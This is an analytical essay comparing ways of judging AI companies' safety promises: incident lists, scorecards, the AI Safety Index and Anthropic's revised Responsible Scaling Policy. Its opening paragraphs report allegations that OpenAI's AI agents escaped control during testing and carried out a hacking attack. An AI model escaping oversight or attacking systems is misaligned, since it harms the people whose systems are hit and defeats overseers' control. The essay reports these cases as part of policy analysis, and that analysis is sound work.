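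Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation that month and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The caption of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and the case centres on the Hugging Face attack rather than the missing risk tiers.

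Bonta nevertheless accuses OpenAI of breaking promises. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but that it "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI did not follow its internal policies. He says the company recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

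Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and withheld details of the full range of incidents (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has ruled on these allegations. A subpoena gives the state access to evidence that the Midas Project could not obtain by reading system cards. If the case goes forward, OpenAI may have to produce internal records showing what it knew about its safeguards when it described them to the public.

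## Does a longer list of incidents mean a less trustworthy company?

Bonta's case against OpenAI relies partly on what the company had told the public about its experiments. He would have had less evidence against a company that had said nothing. Companies that say less also give less material to anyone compiling a list of broken promises. When Stein-Perlman published his list, a reader asked whether the short section on Google DeepMind, which is based in London, might only mean that he lived in the San Francisco Bay Area and heard more about the companies there. He replied on AI Lab Watch that readers should "read a bit into it", but confirmed that he lived in the Bay Area and added that the people around him were especially aware of what happened at Anthropic.

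Where he lived affected which incidents he heard about. He also warned that OpenAI and Anthropic made more commitments, which he thought was good, and so had more promises to break. He added that xAI's lack of incidents did not show that it was virtuous or trustworthy.

### Counts and rates

The invented figures below show how far this can distort a comparison.

| Company | Checkable promises | Broken promises | Breaches known to outsiders | Share of promises broken |
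|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| B | 4 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | Cannot be calculated |

Company A kept nine in ten of its promises and company B kept only half. A list of incidents would still make A look worst, with three entries for A, one for B and none for company C. We can't tell from these figures whether C is scrupulous or reckless.

A rate would be fairer than a count, but it is hard to calculate. Someone would have to decide what counts as a single promise, when one safety framework can contain dozens. A company could also improve its rate by promising easy things. And a rate gives every breach the same weight. An October 2024 review still on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026) lists four ways the company fell short of the letter of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in the framework's first year. One was finishing a round of evaluations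 three days late. In a simple tally, that delay would count as much as OpenAI's failure to give the Superalignment team the computing power its staff expected. It would count against Anthropic only because the company had set itself a deadline, checked whether it had met it and published the result.

This defence of companies that talk a lot about safety applies only to broken promises. OpenAI's threats over vested equity broke no specific promise, and they would have been just as bad coming from a company that never spoke about safety.

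A company's silence also hurts outsiders, because it leaves them no stated standard to hold the company to. xAI may have behaved no worse after it published its limit on lying by its models than it did in 2024, but outsiders could now check its behavior against that limit. Stein-Perlman wanted companies to announce their good actions and, as he wrote on AI Lab Watch, to demonstrate them where relevant. He thought they should get credit for doing so.

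### Asking every company the same questions

Another approach is to choose the questions first and then ask them about every company. Wang, Huang and colleagues did this for the sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

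The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports work out at 17%.)

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, not that the company had broken it. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. Some points were also very easy to earn. Companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for watermarking. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that undercut it. Meta, for example, earned the point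 for protecting children through its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The researchers excluded leaks and press reports, so OpenAI's exit agreements could not affect its score. OpenAI lost the point awarded for empowering trust and safety teams, but only because its own documents did not show that it had done so.

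The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) does take news reports into account. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Companies did worst on "existential safety", their plans for keeping very advanced AI under control. No company got more than a D+ for this in the institute's table of grades, although its summary gives the maximum as C-.

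The institute also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits. Reviewers called this "moving goalposts". The four companies had also gradually reversed bans on military uses of their models.

An overall grade can hide a serious incident. The Future of Life Institute criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, yet Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the same edition. The grades may also depend on how willing a company is to talk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. Those four include all three companies that failed. The grades don't show whether careless companies are less likely to fill in surveys or whether companies that don't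 fill them in miss out on credit for work they have done. Axios also noted that several of the reviewers are prominent advocates who worry about advanced AI. Mistral objected that the approach penalises companies that release their model weights, because their customers add the safety controls.

The table sets these results beside what Stein-Perlman said about his list.

| Company | Stein-Perlman on his list, July 2024 | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Safety Index, July 2026 |
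|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More incidents than quieter companies | 83% | C |
| Anthropic | More incidents than quieter companies | 80% | C+ |
| Google, including DeepMind | Short section | 77% | C |
| xAI | No known incidents | Did not sign | F |

The two companies with the worst records on the list did best in the White House study and took the top two places in the index. The methods partly explain this reversal, since a company that publishes a lot earns points on a scorecard but risks more entries on a list of incidents. The scorecards also measure whether a company does what outside experts think a careful developer should do, and a company could do well on that and still mislead its staff or its board.

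### Lists by critics

ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees* looks more like Stein-Perlman's page. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants much stricter control of advanced AI, describes the list as a collection of "inconsistent statements, shifting baseline tactics, and promises broken" by AI companies and their leaders. Each entry pairs something a company or its leader said with something they did.

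Some entries show only an apparent inconsistency, which is a much lower bar than a broken promise. One contrasts Altman's warning that AI could mean "lights out for all of us" with his later statement that his worst fear was the effect on industry. He may have tailored his message to his audience or changed his mind, but neither would break a promise. Another entry pairs Dario Amodei's support for government testing and auditing with Anthropic's lobbying against a Californian proposal for both. Someone can want regulation and still think a particular bill is bad, so readers would need to know what Anthropic objected to. ControlAI has a better case when it says that Anthropic promised not to advance the state of the art and then advertised Claude 3.5 Sonnet as raising "the industry bar for intelligence". But that case still depends on whether Anthropic made the promise in public and how it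 was worded.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises nine criticisms of Anthropic that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin published in October 2026. They included computing deals worth $500 billion and a team designing Anthropic's own chips, neither of which breaks a promise. Amodei answered with a list of safety measures that he said had cost Anthropic a lot of money, such as supporting SB 53, delaying its Mythos model and putting strict biological safeguards on its models. He argued that these far outweighed Calvin's list. Mowshowitz accepted that the costs were substantial, but thought that in several cases the company had to act as it did for other legitimate reasons.

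Amodei was right that a list of failings leaves out a company's sacrifices. But sacrifices are better evidence of what a company values than of whether it will keep a particular promise. The item on Calvin's list most relevant to whether Anthropic will keep a promise is its decision in February 2026 to rewrite the Responsible Scaling Policy. Stein-Perlman's list does not cover that decision because he had stopped maintaining his site five months earlier.

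### Breaking a promise and revising one

Anthropic published the policy in September 2023, before any other company had a similar framework. It set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, quotes Anthropic's description of the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would have to pause.

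But the policy always had an escape clause. In the 2023 version, the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, released in October 2024, Anthropic widened it to allow lowering safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic still said in that version's changelog that it was "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

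Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to keep its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, but security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing its models is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic promises to delay development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't show that the risk is contained, or if all its leading competitors have strong safety measures and it has yet to match them.

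The company also added a Risk Report and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It will publish the report every three to six months and must explain in it why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. It will maintain the roadmap as a list of goals that it calls "not hard commitments".

Anthropic's main reason was that if it paused while competitors carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic into a pause that he thought would do little public good, so staff felt enormous pressure to conclude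 that no model had crossed one. He did not think they had judged unreasonably, but he wanted to remove that pressure.

The Center for AI Safety wrote in *AI Safety Newsletter #69* that Anthropic and its rivals had progressively weakened their safety commitments as the profits at stake grew. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to do the same. They also pointed out that a pause would have alarmed the public in a way a Risk Report could not. They still came to accept the new version of the policy, because they had never expected Anthropic to pause and preferred an honest policy to one it would not follow.

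I would not call this a broken promise in the strict sense, if a promise is broken only when the company fails to do something that was due.

The old policy had not required a pause by February 2026, and Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons. But Anthropic was getting close to triggering the old requirements. On 10 February, it said that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". If a model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to publish a case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one. Anthropic gained little from the timing, since it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

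The timing of an earlier revision looks worse. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its next security standard so that the company no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It began applying the standard the same month. Changing a requirement just before having to meet it is hard to distinguish from missing it, even if the original requirement was unrealistic, as Karnofsky thinks it was.

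Accounts from within Anthropic also differ on how firm the pause pledge was. Karnofsky stresses that the company could always revise the policy, though he concedes that it was easy to think Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". But in version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic describes the old commitment as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". People who took the pledge as unconditional therefore read it much as the company later did. They have good reason to put less weight on Anthropic's next long-range promise, even if the new policy is better.

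Anthropic's rewritten policy follows Stein-Perlman's advice to separate plans from binding commitments and to make some promises conditional on what rivals do. But he also wanted companies to explain how they could get assurance about those rivals, and Anthropic says it will often lack the information and have to use its best judgment. Outsiders will find it hard to show that the conditions for such a promise have been met. They also have to keep track of changes in the wording, because Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July.

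The softer goals have produced some results. Anthropic reports in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that in October it met a goal due in January 2027. It had built an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons filters and compared it with outside participants in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding such workarounds. Anthropic chose this goal itself and also judged whether it had met it.

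On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, Amodei wrote that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A list of broken promises doesn't record restraint that a company is no longer committed to. But under the old policy, outsiders knew which safeguards Anthropic needed before it could go ahead, and they could have held the company to them when it decided to resume.
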